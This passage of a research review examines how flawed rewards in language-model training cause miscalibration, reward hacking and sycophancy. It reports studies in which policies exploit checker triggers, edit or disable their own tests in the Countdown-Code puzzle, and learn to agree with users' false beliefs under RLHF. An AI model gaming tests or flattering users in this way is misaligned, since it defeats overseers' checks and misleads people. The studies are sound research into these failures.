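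The proof leaves out the fact that better accuracy also reduces overconfidence. A model that is 90% confident and 60% accurate can close the gap by becoming more accurate. If the calibration penalty is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, including this effect removes the conflict whenever confidence varies less across responses than correctness does. This is common because correctness is always 0 or 1, while stated confidence usually stays within a narrow range. The theorem also concerns individual training steps, so it doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' result that the best policy under RLCR is both accurate and calibrated.

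The evidence on accuracy is also mixed. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems and found slightly higher accuracy with RLCR (65.3%) than with RLVR (64.2%). Accuracy may therefore fall, but whether it does depends on training details that nobody has yet identified.

Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness and separately rewards the words that state confidence for calibration. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 across the five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

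However, DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. The target for each response is halfway between its own correctness (0 or 1) and the group's accuracy, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and that target. If 60% of a group's answers are right, the targets are 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones. A model that can't tell which answers are right minimizes its average penalty by always stating 80%, which is 20 points above its actual accuracy. DCPO's good results may depend on the model recognizing some of its own mistakes.

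### Habits of stating high confidence

A calibration penalty can correct only the confidence levels that a policy produces. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. During training with RLCR, the policy's stated confidence mostly moved between a few high values.

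Rare responses have little effect on the average update, as in the simplified policy that Shang and colleagues analyzed. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, but states 95% confidence in 99% of its responses and 30% confidence in the other 1%. The honest statement of 30% has a much lower expected Brier score, 0.21 instead of 0.63. But the average update towards it is about 25 times weaker than if the model gave both statements equally often, and a group of eight responses has only an 8% chance of containing it.

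After RLCR training, the model's confidence still didn't fall enough on harder questions. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and replaced each response's stated confidence with a mixture of the question's success rate and the response's correctness. They selected equal numbers of examples at each confidence level so the model would learn to use the whole range. They trained it on the confidence statements in all the responses, but on the reasoning only in the correct ones, to avoid teaching it bad reasoning.

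With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other tasks, and accuracy rose by nearly two points on both. Calibration also improved for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested, including DCPO. Some of the overconfidence that remains after training with a sound reward therefore comes from the starting model.

### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

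A reward can also favor errors directly. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training a model to be sycophantic damages its calibration. Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on prompts containing planted wrong answers, with a reward of +1 for agreeing with them, −1 for contradicting them and +0.2 for hedging. Sahoo then tested the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the four options.

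Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 in the original model to 0.103 after sycophancy training. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and the 95% confidence intervals, 0.075 to 0.126 and 0.082 to 0.135, largely overlap. A comparison model trained on correct answers to trivia questions had an ECE of 0.099. These results don't demonstrate calibration collapse, despite the paper's title.

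Even a larger difference would have been hard to interpret, because the reward also gave up to 0.5 points for confident language. Any increase in confidence could have come from that bonus rather than from learning to agree with errors. The training may also have been too weak to reveal an effect. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance limited what 750 training steps could change.

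Sahoo also applied a correction that adjusts the option probabilities using 200 held-out questions. This lowered the sycophancy-trained model's ECE to 0.042. The corrected ECE was 0.037 for the model trained on trivia and 0.060 for the original model. Even if the sycophantic reward did some lasting damage to calibration, the model was better calibrated than the original after both were corrected.

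## Reinforcement learning with faulty answer keys and checkers

Sahoo rewarded wrong answers on purpose, but developers more often do so by accident, because an answer key contains mistakes or a checking program misses some errors. Published experiments seem to disagree about how much harm this does, mainly because they differ in whether the model can learn to produce the rewarded errors. In one, a model learned mathematics almost as well as usual when the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. In another, a checker that accepted any response containing a certain word left a model unable to do sums.

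### Rewards flipped at random

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They flipped the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned 1 and every right answer earned 0. The model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.9% with correct rewards and at 72.0% with 40% of the questions flipped. With 50% flipped, training collapsed.

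These results fit the J formula. With 40% of the questions flipped, the checker accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so J is 0.2 and right answers keep a small advantage. At 50%, J is zero and the reward carries no information. The policy had little chance to memorize which questions had flipped rewards, because accuracy leveled off within 150 steps. At 128 questions per step, the policy would have seen at most 19,200 of the 57,000 questions by then.

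The speed of the improvement is harder to explain. A J of 0.2 should slow learning about fivefold, yet the noisy run came close to the clean one within the same 150 steps. Much of the gain may not have depended on correct feedback. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded 40 stock phrases that tend to accompany careful reasoning. The same model peaked at 70.2%, then got worse because it kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space for a final answer. The reward included a penalty for repetition, but the model largely avoided it by trying a new approach each time.

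A Qwen model's high score on MATH-500 after training with noisy rewards may also be weak evidence that it learned from those rewards. *Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math models can improve greatly even with random rewards, while Llama and OLMo models do not. In their synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi put the gain on MATH-500 at 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones, and note that the gain largely vanished on a newer competition. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

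Other models tolerate less noise. When Lv and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of the questions flipped, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. They attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training. Size alone doesn't explain it, because Qwen-2.5-3B, a smaller model, only learned more slowly with 40% flipped.

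Researchers disagree about whether it is worse to flip the rewards for all responses to a question or for individual responses. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping individual responses only makes the rewards sparser and has little effect on the final result. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues found individual flips more harmful in coding tasks. Flipping all responses for up to 15% of questions kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

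Comparing responses within a group, as GRPO does, could produce this pattern. Suppose that all eight responses in a group are correct. If the verifier marks the whole group incorrect, all eight earn zero and the policy doesn't change. If it instead marks each response incorrect independently with a probability of 10%, at least one is marked incorrect 57% of the time. When exactly one is, it gets an advantage of −2.6 and the others get +0.4. These false signals average out to zero, but they make training noisier, and they become more common as the policy improves and more groups are entirely correct. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't compare responses within groups, so this problem may not have arisen in their experiments.

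Random errors can also lower the final score when training ends before the policy has caught up. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, and part of the drop may come from its lack of clipping. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, the clean run's final score was 20.8%. With J at 0.3, the final score was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

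### An answer key made of the model's own mistakes

*Spurious Rewards* had also tested an extreme case of fixed errors, an answer key that supposedly contained only wrong answers. A model trained on that key scored within 5 points of one trained on correct answers, which suggested that the quality of the key hardly mattered.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked that key, which consisted of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that an automatic comparison had marked as incorrect. They found that eight of a random sample of 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference listed only one, and some correct answers were in a form that the comparison didn't recognize.

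To remove the correct answers, they asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, compared the key with those lists, and had GPT-5 judge the cases the comparison didn't settle. They then checked 100 of the remaining entries by hand and found no mistakes. This removed 16.4% of the original key and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

Training on the cleaned key clearly lowered accuracy. Compared with a model trained on correct answers, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems. The average loss grew with the share of wrong answers in the key, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong.

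Much of this loss came from the absence of correct feedback. Zhu and Kang also trained a model by rewarding it only for putting its answer in the required format. The model trained on wrong answers did about as well as this format-only model on some tests and up to 5.6 points worse on others. Learning the wrong answers therefore accounts for at most about half of the gap to clean training.

A model easily learns wrong answers that it already gives. Suppose the model gives the key's wrong answer in 20% of its attempts. A group of 16 responses, the size Zhu and Kang used, then has a 97% chance of containing that answer. If the model rarely made that mistake, it would seldom earn the faulty reward. During training, the model with the wrong key earned about two and a half times as much reward as the one with the correct key.

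Every entry in the answer key was wrong, so an honest policy that solved every problem would have received no reward. The noise ceiling was therefore about zero, and the policy was above it from the beginning. Its responses also became less varied than with clean training. Zhu and Kang interpret this as overconfidence, but establishing that would require comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. The loss of variety did reduce the benefit of multiple attempts. With one attempt per problem, the trained model was more accurate than the original, but with several attempts, it was up to 6.1 points less likely to find a correct answer at least once.

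An answer key of random numbers did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. Such a key accepts right and wrong answers at about the same low rate, so J is close to zero and the theory predicts drift in no particular direction, though here the drift was harmful.

Zhu and Kang then tested five modified training methods with half of the answer key wrong, including one designed to correct for reward errors. None performed nearly as well as training with a clean key, even though the correction method received the true error rate. That method assumes errors occur independently of the question and response, so it can't identify which entries are wrong.

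Human mistakes had a similar effect in a different task. BIRD is a dataset of questions that a model must translate into database queries. Zhu and Kang examined 600 of its training questions and corrected 372. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and corrected versions. On a corrected test set, the models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. Training made ten passes through the data, so the models could have memorized wrong answers, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of memorization from that of losing correct feedback.

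### Errors that depend on the response

Egashira and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of error types. They used sums of three to six decimal numbers, for which a program can calculate the exact answer, and added one kind of error at a time to the checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, starting from about 20% accuracy. Every question was new, so a model could benefit only from checker errors that it could trigger on any question.

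The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
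| Accepts any response with the name of a programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind when half of its correct answers went unrewarded. The format error did almost no lasting harm, because the policy learned to write its answers differently. In a more extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write responses that the language detector misclassified. Both avoided the false negatives and then improved at arithmetic, though more slowly than usual.

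False positives were more harmful. When the checker accepted near misses, the policy learned to produce them, and within about 50 steps nearly all of its wrong answers passed. Almost every response in a group then earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from. Accuracy stayed above its starting level but levelled off well below the clean run's.

The two word triggers led to different outcomes because the model learned the style of response associated with each word. Responses that opened politely usually still contained correct arithmetic. With the programming trigger, the model wrote code that it couldn't run and then made up the result. Training with the polite trigger also preserved most of the model's ability. After this training, Qwen found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 90.0% of the questions, compared with 91.0% after clean training and 4.0% after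 training with the programming trigger.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. Four examples from OLMo3-7B show how the outcome depends on a trigger's frequency and its conditional advantage, which is positive if responses containing the phrase tend to be better than average.

| Type of phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
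|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an addition step | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| Copied from the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| Part of another addition step | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| Announcement of a check | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases were about equally common, but one led to a plateau and the other to collapse. In the collapse, the model repeated the instructions instead of answering. The second and fourth phrases had nearly the same conditional advantage, but the rarer one faded and did no apparent harm.

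Accepting fewer wrong answers can make the outcome worse. In another test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but both models ended up less accurate than with the two-sided range. A likely reason is that the one-sided reward pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Some triggers did less damage because they were hard to produce or didn't always work. When the checker accepted responses of a certain length, the policy seldom learned to hit that length reliably, so training was usually only delayed. When the programming trigger worked 80% of the time, training slowed but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, a response with the trigger earned about half a point on average, compared with a full point for a correct answer, and the policy stopped using the trigger and learned almost normally.

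Using the exact checker on one step in ten mostly fixed the plateaus, but preventing collapse with the programming trigger required using that checker on every other step. Even then, the trigger often remained because the policy learned to include it in correct responses, which satisfied both checkers.

The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but it depended on the model's existing habits. An instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters never produced the programming trigger, so that error had no effect on it. The same model did worse than the others with near misses. At most tolerances its accuracy declined during training, probably because it could already get close to the right answer and gained no extra reward from becoming exact.

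Egashira and colleagues planted these errors, but existing checkers have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. In one study, a policy trained against a language-model judge came to open 94% of its responses with the same stock phrase. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. Retraining the judge to reject the inputs that had fooled it eliminated all eight collapses observed across two datasets, which is strong evidence that the judge's false positives had caused them.

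### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether the errors in an existing set of programming tests have similar effects. MBPP is a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, which some wrong programs pass. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 100 tests per task. Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 tasks, with the same random seeds and computing budget. The original tests determined the reward for one set, and the additional tests determined it for the other. Zhang chose the main comparison and the criteria for judging it before running the experiment.

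After 400 steps with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the models rewarded by the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward in training than those rewarded by the additional tests. On tasks that neither group had trained on, the models rewarded by the additional tests were ahead by 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.7. Both groups improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks. The leaky original tests therefore inflated the training score without measurably affecting ability.

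The policy also did not learn to exploit the leaks more often. In the first quarter of training, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter, a difference well within what chance would produce. Zhang then trained two other models for 800 steps and again found no increase, although one of those experiments could easily have missed a small one. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training had mostly continued to reward existing mistakes.

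Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that had failed the additional tests and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits, so part of the 8.4-point gap comes from the stricter tests rejecting acceptable programs.

Because of the leaks, the update sometimes favored only wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program failed the additional tests. But each leaky task accepted different wrong programs, so a mistake that passed on one task was of little use on another. In the task with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on one to repeat.

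It also matters that MBPP's original tests still accepted correct programs. A wrong program could earn full reward, but a correct one could too, so improving didn't reduce the policy's reward. In Zhu and Kang's answer key, by contrast, each wrong entry rewarded a mistake and rejected the right answer.

Zhang's experiment was limited to short tasks and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and it could not reliably detect a loss between 0.2 and 1.5 points. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the main model improved by 1.6 points less under the leaky reward, but a second model showed the reverse.

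### Learning to tamper with the test

A policy can gain more reward from a flaw that works on every task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment around a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both, so it can earn reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. A separate check, not used in training, determines whether the solution is correct.

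Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on 4,000 puzzles without showing them any examples of cheating. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to tamper, while the other six improved at the puzzles without learning to. By the end of training, the 3B model was cheating in about 60% of its responses, always by changing the puzzle into one it could solve.

A small number of examples of cheating had a large effect. The experimenters first fine-tuned the other six models on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. They kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 190 (1.2%) in which o4-mini had cheated. The six models hardly cheated after this stage, but once reinforcement learning began, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to cheat in 80% to 90% of their responses. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated. The 7B model cheated by disabling the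 test, unlike the 3B model that had learned to cheat without examples.

To test the effect of the cheating examples, Khalifa and colleagues varied their share of a fixed set of 2,000 solutions from 5% to 20%. Three smaller models all began to cheat sooner when the share was higher. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already sometimes produces, and the examples made cheating common enough to be reinforced.

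Removing cheating solutions from the training data may not stop a model from learning to cheat. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a LessWrong post, describes prompting a model to cheat on coding tasks, discarding every response that cheated, and fine-tuning the model on the remaining honest responses without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. The model still became more likely to cheat. The post's explanation is that the honest responses contained reasoning about how to cheat, and the model learned from it. This was supervised training with no errors in the labels, so it shows that a tendency to game can arise without a faulty checker, which can then reinforce it.

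### Why the findings differ

The type of error explains most of the disagreement. Lv and colleagues' flips favored no particular wrong answer, and each of Zhang's leaks was specific to one task. By contrast, Egashira and colleagues' triggers and the editable test in Countdown-Code each offered one method that worked on every question. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

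Wrong answer keys are an intermediate case. A policy can't use one wrong entry to earn reward on an unrelated question, but if the wrong entries match mistakes it already tends to make, they reinforce those mistakes across many questions. Errors specific to each question can therefore still lower accuracy on new questions.

Model size has no simple effect in these experiments. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 1.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Zhu and Kang found that wrong database queries harmed even a 685-billion-parameter model. In Countdown-Code, the two models that cheated most after seeing examples were among the largest, but Llama-3.1-8B, which is of similar size, did not cheat. A model's existing tendencies seem to matter more than its size, although a larger model may be able to carry out exploits that a smaller one can't.

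The evidence covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Several important results also depend on a single training run. The most capable current models may find flaws sooner, and may find flaws that the models in these studies missed.

Training length matters because policies take longer to find some flaws than others. The near-miss error took about 50 steps to learn. Gupta and Joshi describe other cases in which the measured and true rewards diverged after about 250 or 450 steps. In an experiment with eight biases planted in a judge, policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A 400-step run without gaming, like Zhang's, is therefore good evidence about flaws that are easy to find but much weaker evidence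 about those that take longer. Longer runs give a policy time to recover from random errors, but also more time to find such flaws.

### Pressure after honest progress ends

None of these experiments isolates what happens when training continues after honest reward has stopped rising. Most introduce the flaw at the start, when the policy can still improve legitimately, so they show that a flaw can cause gaming but not that an unreachable target does. In Zhang's 800-step runs, the share of programs that passed the stricter tests was still rising at the end, so the policy hadn't reached the point where the pressure hypothesis predicts more gaming.

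Countdown-Code, by Khalifa and colleagues, comes closer to supporting the hypothesis. Some models started cheating when their true reward stopped rising, as the hypothesis predicts. But the cheating could have caused the plateau. Once tampering earns full reward, solving the puzzle earns nothing extra, so training no longer pushes the policy to get better at it. Other models abandoned correct solutions they could already produce, which a shortage of honest reward doesn't explain.

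Gupta and Joshi also describe a study by Wu and Tang of policies that could overwrite their own test. Early attempts to cheat failed and became less common, but cheating later returned and succeeded, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. This supports the idea that a lack of honest ways to earn reward encourages gaming. However, legitimate reward can be scarce because the tasks are still too hard for the policy, which is different from having reached a noise ceiling. Tasks with no valid solution rule out honest success, but tests that use them usually measure models that have already finished training.

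An experimenter could test directly whether the ceiling causes gaming by hiding one number in 20% of Egashira and colleagues' sums, so that an honest policy could score little more than 80%. A second policy would train on the complete sums, with the same flawed checker and rare trigger. If the first policy began using the trigger more often after its honest score leveled off near 80%, while the second kept improving without using it, the ceiling would be the likely cause. Training both policies for different lengths of time would then show whether more pressure leads to more gaming.

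## Human ratings: disagreement, bias and sycophancy

Developers use human ratings for tasks that a program can't easily check, such as giving sound advice or a helpful explanation. They ask people to compare responses, train a reward model on those choices, and then train the policy against the reward model. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could produce sycophancy if raters' mistakes tend to favor answers that agree with the user.

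### From comparisons to a reward

A rater usually sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model converts many such choices into a score for each response by assuming that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%. If 70% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and if 90% do, it is 2.2.

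The reward model learns the scores by minimizing log loss on the raters' choices, which penalizes exaggerated score gaps. For the 70% pair, the expected loss is 0.61 nats with a gap of 0.85 but 0.95 nats with a gap of 3. With enough ratings, the learned gap therefore ends up near 0.85.

The policy has no such limit, because its reward is the score itself. Without a KL penalty, it maximizes its reward by always giving responses like A. The model can therefore end up always following a preference that three in ten raters don't share, even when the reward model is perfectly accurate.

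### Rater agreement and the ceiling

The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is usually higher than the rate at which two raters agree. If 70% of raters prefer A, two random raters agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always picks A matches 70% of individual choices. If the test uses the majority vote of five raters, always picking A matches that vote 84% of the time.

More generally, if two random raters agree on a share a of comparisons, the ceiling on accuracy in predicting one rater's choice lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. If they agree on 72%, for example, the ceiling is between 72% and 83%. The ceiling equals the agreement rate only if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A reward model that is also given the rater's identity could exceed this ceiling.

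Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that a reward model with 52 billion parameters predicted about 72% of crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. A simple regression reached 71.3% using only 23 features of each pair of responses, such as which was more truthful. These very different models may have scored nearly the same because both are close to the ceiling, or because both are missing the same information.

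High agreement among raters doesn't prove that their ratings are good, because a shared misconception raises both their agreement and the ceiling on the measured score while making the labels less accurate.

Raters also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 such cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the paired prompts had the same meaning but different wording. Their ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated the harm of a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls as 100 in one wording and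 0 in another.

### Three sources of disagreement

Some disagreement comes from careless errors. If a fifth of all choices are coin flips, a 70% preference shrinks to 66% and the score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66. This noise weakens the reward, but the better response still scores higher.

Other disagreement reflects real differences in taste. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. Training on such ratings favors the majority's taste over the minority's, but the majority does not necessarily prefer flattery.

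Unlike random disagreement, a shared preference for agreeable answers doesn't average out over more ratings. If most raters prefer the response that supports the user, whether or not the user is right, collecting more ratings only makes the reward model learn that preference more reliably.

It can be hard to tell these sources apart. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave clearly different ratings to an identical response. They judged that the rater had no real opinion to report in 25 cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer to a controversial question was balanced or evasive.

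Inconsistent raters can also be biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13 points lower, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Random answering may explain some of this, since a person who answers at random averages about 50 and so looks lenient about prompts that careful raters put at 90. The raters were judging the harm of prompts, so the results don't show a bias toward agreeing with users.

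*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes another possible source of shared bias. Raters who work for long periods under stress might come to prefer responses that quickly offer strong emotional validation. These shifts would average out if they were independent and centered on each rater's usual judgment, but not if most raters shifted the same way. Shared working conditions could also correlate raters' errors, so that each additional rating adds less information. With a correlation of 0.05 between any two raters' errors, 100 ratings of a pair of responses carry about as much information as 17 independent ones.

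Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and an audit plan but no data on whether such shifts occur. Testing the hypothesis would require records of when each person worked and what they had seen before, which preference datasets seldom include.

### Do raters favor agreement?

Sharma and colleagues found early evidence that raters favor sycophantic responses. They had GPT-4 label the features of 15,000 response pairs from HH-RLHF, then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices with the others held equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful responses.

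The researchers then tested whether people and reward models prefer truth to agreement when the user is wrong. For 266 common misconceptions, crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive one that agreed. The workers couldn't look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the agreeing response to the explained correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. It preferred the agreeing response to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. These rates don't describe typical comparisons, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts, which made those responses unusually persuasive.

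A larger audit, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker and less uniform preference for agreeable responses. It used a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

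| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The two responses were often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was reasonable, because agreement is the right response to a valid claim. The clearest sign of a harmful bias comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Its raters favored the more agreeable response to invalid moral claims by a margin of 23.4%. Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study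 differences in values, shows no such bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, raters rightly reward agreement, but the reward model may still learn a general association between agreement and reward. If users are right 90% of the time, an answer that agrees with the user is accurate 90% of the time. Agreement is then a shortcut, like the water background in the Waterbirds photographs, and it fails when the user needs correcting.

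The lean may also depend on who does the rating. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that people might reward agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistaken belief. The second reason should matter most when people rate responses to their own prompts. The paper therefore conjectures that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than using independent raters, but doesn't test it. The audit can't settle the question because its three datasets also differ in their instructions, raters and topics.

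### How optimization amplifies a lean

Shapira and colleagues work out when training on a learned reward increases sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and let A be 1 if a response endorses that belief and 0 if it corrects it. They use the standard idealized result of training with a KL penalty, in which

new probability of a response ∝ its starting probability × e^(βr),

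where r is the reward and β is the optimization pressure. A weaker KL penalty means a larger β. The change in the rate of agreement is then

covariance of A and e^(βr) / average of e^(βr),

with both quantities calculated over the starting model's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses tend to have higher values of e^(βr).

Because A is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). Here p is the starting rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting responses, respectively. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, p is close to zero, so moderate pressure changes little.

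Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, and raters prefer any agreeing response to any correction 70% of the time. The reward gap between agreeing and correcting is then 0.85, and each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 7/3. The agreement rate rises to 61% at β = 1, 78% at β = 2 and 95% at β = 4. When raters' preference is weaker, a similar rise requires a larger β. If they choose agreement 56% of the time, which is about the largest effect of any feature in the HH-RLHF regression, the rate reaches 88% at β = 10.

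When the pressure is weak, the covariance condition means that agreement increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. Stronger pressure gives more weight to the highest rewards, which can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every agreeing response earns 1, while 90% of corrections earn 0 and 10% earn 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.3, and a starting rate of 40% rises to 45% at β = 0.5. At β = 2 it falls to 11%, because most of the probability shifts to the corrections that earn 3. A few very persuasive agreeing responses could have the opposite effect. As with the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied, average rewards are then a poor guide to the result of strong optimization.

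Best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N responses, follows a similar rule. The change in agreement is N times the covariance between A and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response. As N grows, the change increasingly depends only on the highest-scoring responses.

Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two kinds of response. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly and there is unlimited data, this average equals the gap in mean reward. A positive average therefore means that optimization, at least when weak, will increase sycophancy.

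Agreement can win most comparisons against corrections and still have a lower mean reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 70% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only once in 3,000 comparisons. Agreement still wins 63% of comparisons overall, but its mean reward is slightly lower than the correction's because the bad responses have a score of −8.

Real raters don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a margin for error. If all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted probabilities are off by two percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. A log-odds of 0.22 corresponds to preferring agreement about 55% of the time.

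### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. The penalty is

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative.

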